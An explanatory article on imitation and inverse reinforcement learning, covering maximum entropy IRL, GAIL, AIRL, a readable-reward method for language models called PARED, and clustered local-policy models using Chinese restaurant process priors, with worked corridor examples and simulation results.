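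Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead. If f is the sum of the features along a path and θ the vector of reward weights, then

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Each of the three routes now has a probability of one third. A path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

This formula also settles a question that Abbeel and Ng left open. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations as the expert. The principle of maximum entropy selects the probability distribution that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, so that it expresses no preference the data don't support. If every action has a certain outcome, the result is exactly the formula above, with the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The algorithm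 finds them in four steps:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from each state. This gives the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to calculate how often the model expects to visit each state, and from this how much of each feature it expects to collect.
4. Raise the weight of every feature that the expert collected more of than the model expects, lower the others, and repeat from step 2 until the two agree.

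If outcomes are random, the calculation relies on the approximation that chance has little effect on how the expert behaves.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving, recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments by features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each. On average, the route it rated most likely matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%, and a model that chooses noisily at each junction, as in the Bayesian method, matched 77.3%. The advantage over the Bayesian model was statistically significant but small. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came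 from learning the drivers' preferences, which both models do.

### A discriminator in place of repeated planning

All these methods plan repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes a new best policy in every round, PolicyWalk keeps track of the best policy for each reward it evaluates, and the maximum entropy method goes through all the states whenever it changes the weights. Repeated planning is practical for a road map, but much harder for a robot with continuous joint angles and no exact model of its environment.

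Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL, avoids the repeated planning. It compares the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, where ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) notes that in a given environment each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches the expert's policy. Feature expectations are a coarser summary, because different policies can share them.

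GAIL uses a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the expert:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish these from the expert's.
3. Reward the policy for states and actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert, and improve it by a limited step of reinforcement learning.
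4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

Each round improves the policy a little instead of solving for it again from the beginning. But the learner has to practise in the environment, which behaviour cloning doesn't require.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) sets out the connection with IRL. GAIL is equivalent to first inferring a reward from the expert (written as a cost, its negative) and then running reinforcement learning on it, with a term that favours random behaviour. But the reward does not survive the procedure. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

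D(s, a) = ρ_expert(s, a) / (ρ_expert(s, a) + ρ_learner(s, a))

If the learner does something twice as often as the expert, D is 1/3. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere and every action earns the same reward, so that final signal could not teach a new robot to walk to the coffee. This is why GAIL returns only a policy, and why the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as IRL. The signals from earlier rounds are no better as a record of the expert's aims, because they depend on what the learner was doing wrong at the time. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that they may not correspond to a true reward.

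A year after GAIL, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL, which gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward remains at the end:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2, which requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). So f is still higher for actions the expert takes often than for those it takes rarely, even though D is the same for both.

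AIRL then splits f into a reward and a correction:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The correction h acts as the value function. In the corridor, suppose g and h are the reward and value columns of the earlier table. A step right from cell 3 then scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, staying there scores 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and a step left scores 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. (AIRL's own h would differ slightly, because it allows for noise in the expert's choices.) The step right scores best because it leads towards the coffee. This difference in scores comes from h, so g can stay at 0, the true reward in cell 3.

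Separating reward from value helps avoid mistaking one for the other. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the true reward and AIRL's reward term g both depend only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant. This result assumes AIRL's behavioural model. In general, some rewards cannot be distinguished, however much data is available. In the original experiments, the rewards AIRL learned still worked after the environment changed, whereas those from unmodified IRL methods generalised poorly.

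### Learning rewards for language models

Supervised fine-tuning gives a language model a policy but no reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, asked whether the same demonstrations could also yield a reward that people can read. Their method, PARED, adapts GAIL to whole answers. It describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model; the proportions of five topics; and the length. A logistic regression classifier learns to separate the expert's answers from the model's. Its inputs are the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights, which anyone can inspect. The reward for an answer is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the expert.

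The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier, because a good answer for an adult may be a bad one for a child. The first test used the reward only to select answers. The open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge compared the one with the highest reward with another picked at random. Excluding ties, the selected answer won 58.2% of the time. For adults alone, it won 54.1% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. The classifiers had been good at separating the expert's answers from the model's, but this helped only modestly in ranking the model's own answers, which tended to be alike.

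The main experiment used the reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning. The classifier was refitted to the model's latest answers as training went on. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each trained model against the original on 400 new questions per audience.

| Training with 4,000 demonstrations | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
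| PARED | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then those scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning and no better than maximising the two scores without demonstrations. When applied after fine-tuning, PARED improved the model, whereas maximising the scores made it worse. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer the expert's answers to its own, did almost as well as PARED, and the margins of error overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning (64.6% against 57.9%), and using both gave 65.5%.

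The results varied with the model and the data. On another set of questions, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone won 71.7% of comparisons and fine-tuning won 56.1%. With Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8%, but fine-tuning followed by the two plain scores won 75.9%. For that model, learning the feature weights from demonstrations worked less well than weighting the two scores equally and ignoring the other features.

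The readable weights were useful when training went wrong. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and left it unchanged. It had learned that longer answers were more likely to be the expert's. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, the classifier came to rate the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own, and the win rate was 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%.

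Leaving length out of the features worked about as well. The fine-tuned model then won 83.7% of comparisons when the classifier was fixed and 84.6% when it was refitted. The model that had not been fine-tuned also won 84.6%, up from 72.1% with length included. For that model, the researchers' choice of features mattered more than whether the reward was kept up to date.

It is also unclear whether PARED improved the model by bringing it closer to the expert. Measured by the eight features, the model's answers became more like the demonstrations when training started from the original Qwen model. Starting from the fine-tuned model gave the best result in the table but made the answers less like the demonstrations. Some of the improvement may also reflect the biases of the single language model that judged all the answers. Despite the paper's title, all the demonstrations came from language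 models. The experiments show that a readable reward can improve a model, but they do not test whether the reward captures what a person wants.

Other recent methods also learn a training signal from demonstrations but do not use the short list of features. As Wiliński and colleagues describe them, RARO (2025) trains a model to reason without an automatic check on its answers. A critic compares the model's answer with the expert's answer to the same question, and the model and the critic learn together. EBFT (2026) rewards answers that match the demonstrations on average in the internal activations of a fixed language model, so it needs no critic. These activations capture far more than eight features but are much harder to interpret.

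VARL (2026) is for tasks where a program can check the result. An answer must first pass the check, and then a discriminator trained on demonstrations scores how it was written. The demonstrations therefore only have to supply what the program can't check. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length, the same shortcut as in PARED, and training became unstable. Using summaries of the stories worked better.

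Fine-tuning is simpler than any of these methods, but like other forms of cloning, it also copies the expert's bad habits. A learned reward can capture a narrower part of the expert's behaviour, and it lets the model train on its own answers as well as the expert's. However, the reward is limited by the discriminator's inputs. If an expert who works with children always checks that the child is safe before answering, PARED cannot learn this unless at least one of its eight features reflects it.

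## How does a clustered local-policy model work?

The model of Šošić and colleagues contains no reward, so unlike IRL it needs no behavioural model. Its two main unknowns are which states the expert treats alike and how often the expert takes each action in each group of states.

### What the model takes as given

The data are the states the expert passes through, s₁ to s_T, without the actions. For example, a camera above the coffee corridor would record the person's position at each moment, but not what they were trying to do. The actions are latent, so the method has to infer them from the movements.

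To do so, the method needs the transition model T. If T were also unknown, T alone could explain any movement. For example, someone who moves from cell 3 to cell 4 may have stepped right, or may have stood still on a floor that carries everybody to the right. Šošić and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing T in advance. They suggest that later work could leave part of T unspecified, for example where physics already restricts how the system can move. T doesn't have to be exact, because the method works one step at a time, whereas small errors in T can accumulate in a method that plans many steps ahead.

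The researcher also supplies a list of possible actions, which may include some that the expert never takes. An engineer who doesn't know a robot arm's maximum torque can list a wide range of torques and use the inference to find which ones the arm uses.

The model does not assume that the expert acts well, or even consistently. Ramachandran and Amir's noisy expert also chooses actions at random, but the reward determines the probabilities, whereas here they can take any values. Šošić and colleagues want to cover cases such as several agents acting against each other, where there may be no optimal deterministic policy, and an agent that acts at random to learn how its environment reacts.

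### One action distribution per state

The simplest version, which Šošić and colleagues call the static model, gives every state its own distribution over actions. These distributions are unknown, so each needs a prior. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. Its parameter α (not the α that measured the expert's reliability in Bayesian IRL) acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations of each action. With α = 1, every possible list of probabilities is equally plausible before any data.

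Suppose for the moment that the actions are known. If the expert has visited a state N times and taken action a on n(a) of those visits, and there are m actions in all, the estimated probability of a is

P(a) = (n(a) + α) / (N + αm)

In the corridor, m is 3. If the expert visits cell 3 four times and steps right each time, then with α = 1 the estimate for "right" is (4 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 5/7, or 71%. "Left" and "stay" get 1/7 each.

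In a cell that the expert never visits, the static model gives every action a probability of 1/3, however many demonstrations there are of the neighbouring cells, because it estimates each state separately. *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Alt, Šošić and Koeppl, 2019) illustrates the problem on a grid of 100 states with four directions of movement. Where there was no data, the separate estimates made all four directions equally likely.

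Larger state spaces make this worse, since the demonstrations cover a smaller share of the states. If positions are continuous, the expert will almost never return to exactly the same state, so each distribution is estimated from at most one action.

### A few controllers for many states

The remedy is to let states share. The clustered model has K local controllers, θ₁ to θ_K, each of which is one distribution over actions. An indicator z(s) assigns every state s to one of them, so the policy is

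π(a | s) = θₖ(a), where k = z(s)

States with the same indicator form a cluster, and the clusters partition the state space. If each state has its own cluster, the model reduces to the static model. Waltz and Fu had already divided a system's states into what they called control situations in 1965, but they used rules of thumb and no demonstrations.

Three controllers are enough for the corridor, with one for cells 1 to 3, one for cell 4, and one for cells 5 and 6. If the expert visits each cell four times, the first controller can draw on 12 steps to the right, which raises the estimate for "right" from 5/7 to 13/15, or 87%. Any cell in that cluster that the expert never visited would get the same estimate.

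Šošić and colleagues give three further reasons for clustering. Position measurements are never perfectly precise, and a model that treats neighbouring states alike is less sensitive to small errors. A short list of representative states can make later planning easier. Experts' senses are also limited, so they cannot react differently to every tiny difference between states.

The complete model multiplies the probabilities of its parts:

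P(states, actions, indicators, controllers) = P(z) · Πₖ Dir(θₖ; α) · P(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P(z) is the prior over partitions, and Dir(θₖ; α) is the Dirichlet prior for controller k. The last product runs over the steps of the demonstration. At each step, the controller for the current state produces an action, and the transition model produces the next state.

### How the sampler works

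The aim is to find the posterior over partitions and controllers, given the states. There are too many possibilities to check them all. Three controllers can be assigned to six cells in 3⁶ = 729 ways, but to a hundred cells in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the demonstration.

Šošić and colleagues therefore use Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns and redraws them in turn, each from its probability distribution given the current values of the rest. Over many rounds, it produces each combination about as often as its posterior probability warrants. One round has three steps, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

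1. Redraw the actions. For each step t, the probability of action j depends on how well it explains the observed movement and how often the current controller chooses it: P(aₜ = j) ∝ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, j) · θₖ(j), where k = z(sₜ).
2. Redraw the cluster assignments. For each state s, the probability of cluster k depends on the prior and on how well controller k explains the actions taken in s: P(z(s) = k) ∝ P(z(s) = k | other assignments) · Πₜ θₖ(aₜ). The product runs over the visits to s.
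3. Redraw the controllers. Let nₖ(j) be the number of times that action j currently occurs in cluster k. The new θₖ comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + nₖ(1), …, α + nₖ(m).

To predict the action in a given state, one looks up that state's controller in each sample and averages the action probabilities across samples. Averaging the controllers themselves would make no sense, because the clusters are numbered arbitrarily. "Controller 1" may be the rule for walking right in one sample and the rule for staying put in another.

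The third step is avoidable. For a Dirichlet prior there is an exact formula for averaging over all possible controllers, so the sampler only has to keep track of actions and assignments. Statisticians call this collapsing. Step 1 then becomes

P(aₜ = j) ∝ (nₖ(j) + α) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, j)

where nₖ(j) leaves out the action that the sampler is redrawing.

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the expert in the same cell. The camera shows the expert in cell 3 at two consecutive moments, so either the expert chose to stay or a step failed. If the cluster of cells 1 to 3 otherwise contains 12 steps to the right, then with α = 1 the weights are 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 for "right", 1 × 1 = 1 for "stay" and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for "left". A failed step to the right is the most likely explanation, at 68%. If cell 3 had its own controller,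 with only four other steps to the right, the weights would be 1, 1 and 0.2, and a failed step to the right would be no more likely than a decision to stay. Sharing a controller therefore also helps to identify the latent actions.

A collapsed sampler has fewer unknowns, so it needs fewer rounds to explore the possibilities, and its estimates vary less. But the actions within a cluster depend on each other through the counts, so the sampler has to redraw them one at a time. The uncollapsed version can redraw them all at once, which may make it the better choice for large data sets.

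### Priors when the number of clusters is fixed

Šošić and colleagues compare several choices for P(z). The simplest is a uniform prior, under which all assignments are equally likely and only the observed actions determine which states share a cluster. A state with no observed actions is then equally likely to belong to any cluster.

A Dirichlet mixing prior also estimates how common each controller is. If c(k) is the number of other states currently in cluster k, then

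P(z(s) = k | other assignments) ∝ c(k) + κ/K

The parameter κ sets how readily a state joins a small or empty cluster. With K = 3 and κ = 1, if three cells are already in the first cluster, two in the second and none in the third, a sixth cell joins them with probabilities of 56%, 39% and 6% respectively. A cell is more likely to join a larger cluster, regardless of where that cluster's members are.

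The Potts prior is the only one of the three that uses location. It comes from a model of interacting particles in physics, and it favours partitions in which nearby states share a cluster:

P(z(s) = k | other assignments) ∝ exp(β · Σ f(d))

The sum covers the other states in cluster k, d is the distance from s to each of them, and f falls as d grows. In one test, Šošić and colleagues used f(d) = exp(−d²) and β = 1.6. With these settings, a cluster member one cell from s multiplies the cluster's weight by 1.8, while a member two cells away multiplies it by only 1.03.

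The prior favours grouping neighbouring states because, in most physical systems, nearby states respond to actions in similar ways, so the best action is usually similar too. This preference is the closest the model comes to an assumption about good behaviour. Because it is only in the prior, the sampler can still separate neighbouring states in which the expert acts differently, given enough data.

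The strength β is hard to learn from the demonstrations, because changing it also changes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Šošić and colleagues instead tried a range of values and kept the one with the smallest error in the predicted policy. They could measure that error because they had written the simulated expert's policy themselves. Someone studying a real expert would need another way to set β.

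### The Chinese restaurant process

With all these priors, the researcher has to choose K. That is reasonable if the researcher knows how many rules the expert uses or wants a description of limited length. But if the researcher also wants to find out the number of rules, the data should determine it.

One way to achieve this is to let K go to infinity in the mixing prior. The weight of each occupied cluster, c(k) + κ/K, then approaches c(k). The weight of each empty cluster, κ/K, approaches zero, but there are so many empty clusters that their combined weight approaches κ. The result is a simple rule:

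- a state joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of states in it;
- a state starts a new cluster with probability proportional to κ.

This is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011), Pitman and Dubins named it after the seemingly endless seating in San Francisco's Chinese restaurants. The states are customers and the clusters are tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty one with probability proportional to κ.

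The number of clusters has no upper limit, but it grows slowly with the number of cells. With κ = 1, before any actions are observed, six cells form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45 clusters on average, and a thousand cells form about 7.5.

The CRP replaces the earlier prior in step 2 of the sampler. Suppose cells 1 and 2 share a cluster, cells 5 and 6 share another, and cell 4 is on its own. The expert visited each cell four times and took the same action on every visit to a given cell. The collapsed sampler redraws the assignment of cell 3, where the expert stepped right all four times. Cell 3 joins cells 1 and 2 with probability 93% and starts a new cluster with probability 6%. The actions in this example are clear enough that location does not matter.

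Without clear actions, the CRP gives poor results because it depends only on cluster sizes. Suppose the corridor has a seventh cell, next to cell 6, and the expert never visits it. If cells 1 to 3 form the "right" cluster and cells 5 and 6 the "left" cluster, the CRP puts cell 7 in the "right" cluster with odds of 3 to 2, even though its two nearest neighbours are both in the "left" cluster.

The CRP ignores location because it is exchangeable. *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (Blei and Frazier, 2009) explains that the probability of a partition stays the same if the customers arrive in a different order. That probability therefore can't depend on which customer is which. Before there is any data, putting the odd-numbered cells in one group and the even-numbered cells in another is as likely as cutting the corridor in half.

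Many programs nevertheless use the CRP to find clusters in space, and Šošić and colleagues explain that these usually cluster the positions themselves. If each cluster has to fit a bell-shaped cloud of points, distant points will not fit the same cloud well. In policy recognition, the clusters have to fit actions, and two states at opposite ends of the space can have identical actions.

### Linking states to states

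Blei and Frazier's solution is to have customers choose other customers instead of tables. In their distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process (ddCRP), every state s has one link, which goes either to another state or back to s itself:

- P(s links to itself) ∝ ν
- P(s links to another state s′) ∝ f(d), where d is the distance from s to s′

A cluster is a set of states connected by links, regardless of direction. For example, suppose cell 1 links to cell 2, cell 2 links to cell 3, and cells 3 and 4 link to themselves. Cells 5 and 6 link to each other, which the process allows. The clusters are {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Different sets of links can produce the same partition, so the partition's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that produce it.

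The decay function f controls how far links tend to reach. The review *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) lists its requirements: it must not rise with distance, its values must be finite and not negative, and it must be zero at infinite distance. In a test on a continuous plane, Šošić and colleagues used

f(d) = 0.99 · exp(−d²) + 0.01

This gives a weight of 0.374 at a distance of 1, 0.028 at a distance of 2, and about 0.010 at any greater distance. Without the constant 0.01, a link across six cells would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the model would hardly ever use one controller in two separate places.

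The right measure of distance isn't always obvious. Two states on opposite sides of a wall may be close in metres but many steps apart. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) uses the ddCRP to group states by subgoal, and suggests measuring distance by the expected number of steps from one state to the other. That number can differ between the two directions, but this isn't a problem because links have a direction too.

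When the self-link weight ν is large, many states link to themselves, so more clusters form and they stay small. Unlike the strength of the Potts prior, ν can be learned along with everything else. Šošić and colleagues gave it a prior with a mean of 10, and in their test on the plane the posterior mean was only 0.024.

### A merge in the corridor

To redraw the link of a state, the sampler first removes the old one. If that link was all that held the cluster together, the cluster splits in two. The sampler then gives each possible new link a weight:

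- ν for a link from the state to itself;
- f(d) for a link to a state in the same cluster;
- f(d) × L for a link that would merge two clusters.

L is a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of all the actions in both clusters if a single controller produced them with their probability if two separate controllers did:

L = P(actions of both clusters together) / (P(actions of first cluster) × P(actions of second cluster))

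The probabilities are averages over all possible controllers, so this sampler is always a collapsed one. With a uniform Dirichlet prior (α = 1) and three actions, the probability of a particular sequence of N actions with counts n₁, n₂ and n₃ is

P = 2 × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! / (N + 2)!

Suppose every step in the corridor succeeds, so the movements show which actions the expert took, and the expert visits each cell four times. In cell 3, the expert stepped right all four times. The first step right has a probability of 1/3, the second 2/4, the third 3/5 and the fourth 4/6. The probabilities rise because each step right makes the next more likely. Their product is 1/15, which matches the formula.

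Should cells 2 and 3 share a controller? Together they have eight steps to the right, which have a probability of 2 × 8!/10! = 1/45. Separately, each cell has a probability of 1/15. The ratio is

L = (1/45) / (1/15)² = 5

so the actions are five times as likely with one controller as with two. A single controller does better because, after four steps right in one cell, it already makes "right" likely in the other. Two separate controllers have to start from 1/3 twice.

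Cells 3 and 5 have four steps right and four steps left between them, with a probability of 2 × 4! × 4!/10! = 1/3150. The ratio is

L = (1/3150) / (1/15)² = 1/14

so two controllers explain these actions 14 times as well as one. The result is the same for cells 3 and 4, since "stay" differs from "right" just as much as "left" does.

Distance now weights these ratios. Suppose that every other cell is still linked only to itself, that ν is 1, and that f is the function given above. These are the weights for the new link from cell 3:

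| Link from cell 3 to | ν or f(d) | L | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | 0.028 | 5 | 0.141 | 4.6% |
| cell 2 | 0.374 | 5 | 1.871 | 61.5% |
| itself | 1 | none | 1 | 32.9% |
| cell 4 | 0.374 | 1/14 | 0.027 | 0.9% |
| cell 5 | 0.028 | 1/14 | 0.002 | 0.07% |
| cell 6 | 0.010 | 1/14 | 0.001 | 0.02% |

Cell 4 is as near to cell 3 as cell 2 is, but its actions match cell 3's less well, which makes it 70 times less likely than cell 2. Cell 1's actions match as well as cell 2's, but its greater distance makes it about 13 times less likely than cell 2. Cell 5 is both farther away and a worse match, so it is about 930 times less likely than cell 2.

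A cell is more likely to join a cluster as the cluster grows. If cells 1 and 2 are already together, L for adding cell 3 is (1/91) / (1/45 × 1/15), or about 7.4, whichever of the two it links to. The probability that cell 3 joins them is 74%, compared with 66% for joining either one alone. Lowering ν from 1 to 0.024 would raise the 74% to 98%.

How much the actions matter relative to distance depends on the amount of data. With one visit per cell instead of four, L is 1.5 when the actions agree and 0.75 when they differ, so the actions can only change the odds by a factor of 2. The factor of 13 between neighbouring cells and cells two apart then matters much more. In a continuous space, where each state has only one observed action, the partition near any point therefore depends heavily on the researcher's choice of f.

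Changing a single link can move a whole group of states. Suppose that cell 3 links to cell 2 and cell 2 links to cell 1. When the sampler removes cell 2's link, cells 2 and 3 separate from cell 1 and can join another cluster together. A CRP sampler would have to move them one at a time, through an intermediate arrangement that may be very unlikely. Blei and Frazier found that their sampler explores the possibilities faster for this reason, even when they set the distances so that the ddCRP gives the same partitions as the ordinary CRP. However, each round takes more computation, because the sampler has to consider a link from every state to every other state and keep track of which states remain connected.

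### States that the expert never visited

A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the model can't have an indicator for each one. Šošić and colleagues include only the states that the expert visited. This keeps the problem finite, but leaving out an unvisited state can change the conclusions about the others.

With ν = 1 and no data yet, cells 1 and 3 have a 5% probability of sharing a cluster if they are the only two cells in the model. Adding cell 2 raises the probability to 19%, because cells 1 and 3 can now be connected through it. This happens even if the expert never visited cell 2. In the ordinary CRP, adding a cell without data doesn't affect the others, a property called marginal invariance. Blei and Frazier prove that the only versions of the ddCRP with this property are the ordinary CRP and combinations of several independent CRPs.

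They regard this as an advantage in some applications, such as modelling how a disease spreads. Learning that a town lies between two cities should raise the estimated chance that the disease passes from one city to the other, even if nobody knows whether the town is infected.

For policy recognition it is mostly a nuisance, because when a robot takes over from an expert, every new state it enters would have to be added to the model and the sampler restarted. Šošić and colleagues argue that states reached after the demonstrations carry no information about how the expert behaves and should not affect the estimate. They therefore freeze the model once the demonstrations end. In a new state, the robot uses the controller of the nearest visited state, which is also the state the new one would most probably link to. They acknowledge that the predictions are then no longer strictly consistent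 with the probability model.

### What the partition is meant to estimate

A model can also carry information from one state to another without clusters. Alt and colleagues let the action probabilities of different states vary together, with a correlation that weakens with distance. In their grid of 100 states, this also gave sensible predictions where the expert had not been. The model has no boundary where one rule replaces another, so it may suit an expert whose behaviour changes gradually, but it leaves no partition to inspect afterwards.

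Šošić and colleagues use the controllers to learn how the expert performs the task, and the partition to learn which information the expert uses. They reason that an expert with limited senses can't tell some states apart and so must treat them alike. If the data support one controller for a group of states, the partition is an estimate of the distinctions the expert draws. In the corridor, the expert seems to need to know only whether the coffee is to the right, here, or to the left.

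If the expert reliably acts differently in two states, something about the states, or about how the expert arrived in them, must make a difference to the expert. But acting the same way in both doesn't show that the expert can't tell them apart. Someone walking to the coffee machine may know whether they are in cell 1 or cell 2 and have no reason to act on it. At most, the partition shows which distinctions the expert needs to behave as observed.

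Even this depends on the prior. A boundary in a rarely visited place may come from the decay function instead of the expert, and two states with similar but not identical behaviour may share a cluster because there was too little data to separate them. The posterior gives some indication of how far to trust a boundary. If cells 3 and 4 are in different clusters in nearly every sample, the data support the division between them. If they are apart in only half the samples, a single partition that separates them would make the boundary look more certain than it is.

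## How well do clustered local policies predict an expert?

Šošić and colleagues tested their model only in simulation, where they could compare each prediction with the expert's true policy.

### An expert that walks in circles

In the first test, the expert tries to circle the origin of a continuous plane. At each step it chooses one of 24 directions, spaced 15° apart, and moves a distance of 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shifts the new position. The expert knows only which of 16 regions it is in. It is also unsure of the best direction, so it picks at random among the best one and the two next to it. It circles the other way when it is more than 5 units from the origin.

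The 16 regions need only 8 controllers, because one controller can serve both an inner region and the outer region opposite it. For example, an anticlockwise walker on the east side of the circle heads north, as does a clockwise walker on the west side.

Šošić and colleagues used 10 demonstrations of 100 steps and repeated the experiment 100 times. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn the predicted probabilities of the directions into the true ones. Work is the amount of probability moved times the angle it moves through.

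Suppose the expert chooses equally among 0°, 15° and 30°. A prediction of 15°, 30° and 45° becomes correct if a third of the probability moves from 45° to 0°, so its error is 45°/3 = 15°. A prediction of 45°, 60° and 75° has an error of 45°, and a prediction of the three opposite directions has an error of 160°. A measure that only counted overlap would rate these last two predictions equally bad. Spreading the probability evenly over all 24 directions gives an error of 80°.

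The model with the mixing prior had the correct number of controllers but predicted only slightly better than an untrained model. Each state has only one step, and steps in neighbouring directions end only 0.26 apart, not much more than the noise, so a single step is weak evidence of which controller produced it. The only other clue is the state's position, which the mixing prior ignores.

The Potts prior and the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process (ddCRP), which both use position, captured the expert's behaviour reasonably well. The ddCRP was the most accurate and needed the fewest rounds of sampling. It also had to infer the number of controllers, and its posterior peaked at the true number. The Potts prior did worse even though its strength had been tuned against the true policy.

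The ddCRP's errors were small inside the regions and largest along the boundaries, forming a windmill pattern. Šošić and colleagues attribute this pattern to the ends of the demonstrations. The region where a demonstration stops contains few data points, so the sampler tends to assign the last ones to the previous region's cluster, which then spreads across the border.

This is good evidence that the method can find local rules where they exist. But the simulated expert had the same structure as the model, with separate regions and one distribution over actions in each. A human expert may not have a true number of controllers to recover.

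### Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

The second set of tests compared the ddCRP model with maximum entropy IRL, Abbeel and Ng's maximum margin IRL, and an earlier clustering method by Šošić and colleagues that assumes a deterministic policy. The first of these tests divided the plane into a 21-by-21 grid of 441 states and limited the actions to eight directions.

Both IRL methods failed to capture the circling because they assumed a reward that depends only on the state. With such a reward, the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable next cell. On a ring of eight cells, if clockwise is strictly better than anticlockwise in cell 2, then cell 3 must be worth more than cell 1. By the same reasoning in cells 4, 6 and 8, cell 5 must be worth more than cell 3, cell 7 more than cell 5, and cell 1 more than cell 7. Cell 1 would then be worth more than itself, which is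 impossible. A reward for being on the ring can explain why the expert stays there, but not why it keeps going in the same direction.

A reward function that depends on the action as well as the state could reward each clockwise step, so the result is evidence against the 2004 and 2008 versions of IRL that Šošić and colleagues tested, not against every possible reward function. The earlier clustering method captured the general direction of movement but not the randomness, because it allows only one action per state.

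The next test suited IRL better. Each cell of a grid had a 1% chance of carrying a reward, and the expert followed the best policy for those rewards. The IRL methods also received the correct discount factor. With few demonstrations, maximum margin IRL predicted best. A handful of rewarded cells determines the best action everywhere, so a reward inferred from a few paths also predicts actions in cells the expert never visited.

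With many demonstrations, the two clustering methods predicted better, and their results varied less. They can estimate the expert's actions directly once there is enough data in each part of the grid. Maximum margin IRL may have fallen behind because it is designed to match the expert's total reward, which can leave individual actions undetermined. The ddCRP can also redraw its cluster boundaries as data accumulate, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment used fixed square regions. It did well even though it had to learn from the data that the expert was deterministic, which the other three methods correctly assumed.

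The last test gave every method 1,000 demonstrations and a wrong transition model, which had 24 directions instead of the true eight and probabilities distorted by random factors. The factors ranged from about 0.41 to 2.41 at half strength, and from 0 with no upper limit at full strength. Because the model's list of actions no longer matched the true one, Šošić and colleagues compared the predicted and true distributions of the next state.

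The ddCRP model was less sensitive to the distortion than the IRL methods, and its results varied much less. A method that works one step at a time instead of planning ahead should have this advantage.

The error measure also favors the clustered model. Suppose the wrong model treats "north" as "north-east". When the expert moves north, the method infers some other action that leads north according to the model, so it predicts the correct next state from the wrong action. A robot that took that action in the real environment would go the wrong way.

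### Limits of the simulations

The test problems, a plane and a 441-state grid, are very small. Šošić and colleagues set most of the parameters by hand, and they caution that a fair comparison is difficult because the methods predict different things and need different information. They used straight-line distance between states, which is natural on an open plane, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two camera images. Apart from the deliberate distortion in the last test, the model always had the correct transition probabilities.

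The predictions also depend on which unvisited states the model includes, because the Potts prior, like the ddCRP, is not marginally invariant. The workaround is to freeze the model and use the nearest visited state's controller. In the circling task, this gave small errors inside the regions, even at points the expert never visited, but the results varied more between repetitions as the distance from the demonstrations grew.

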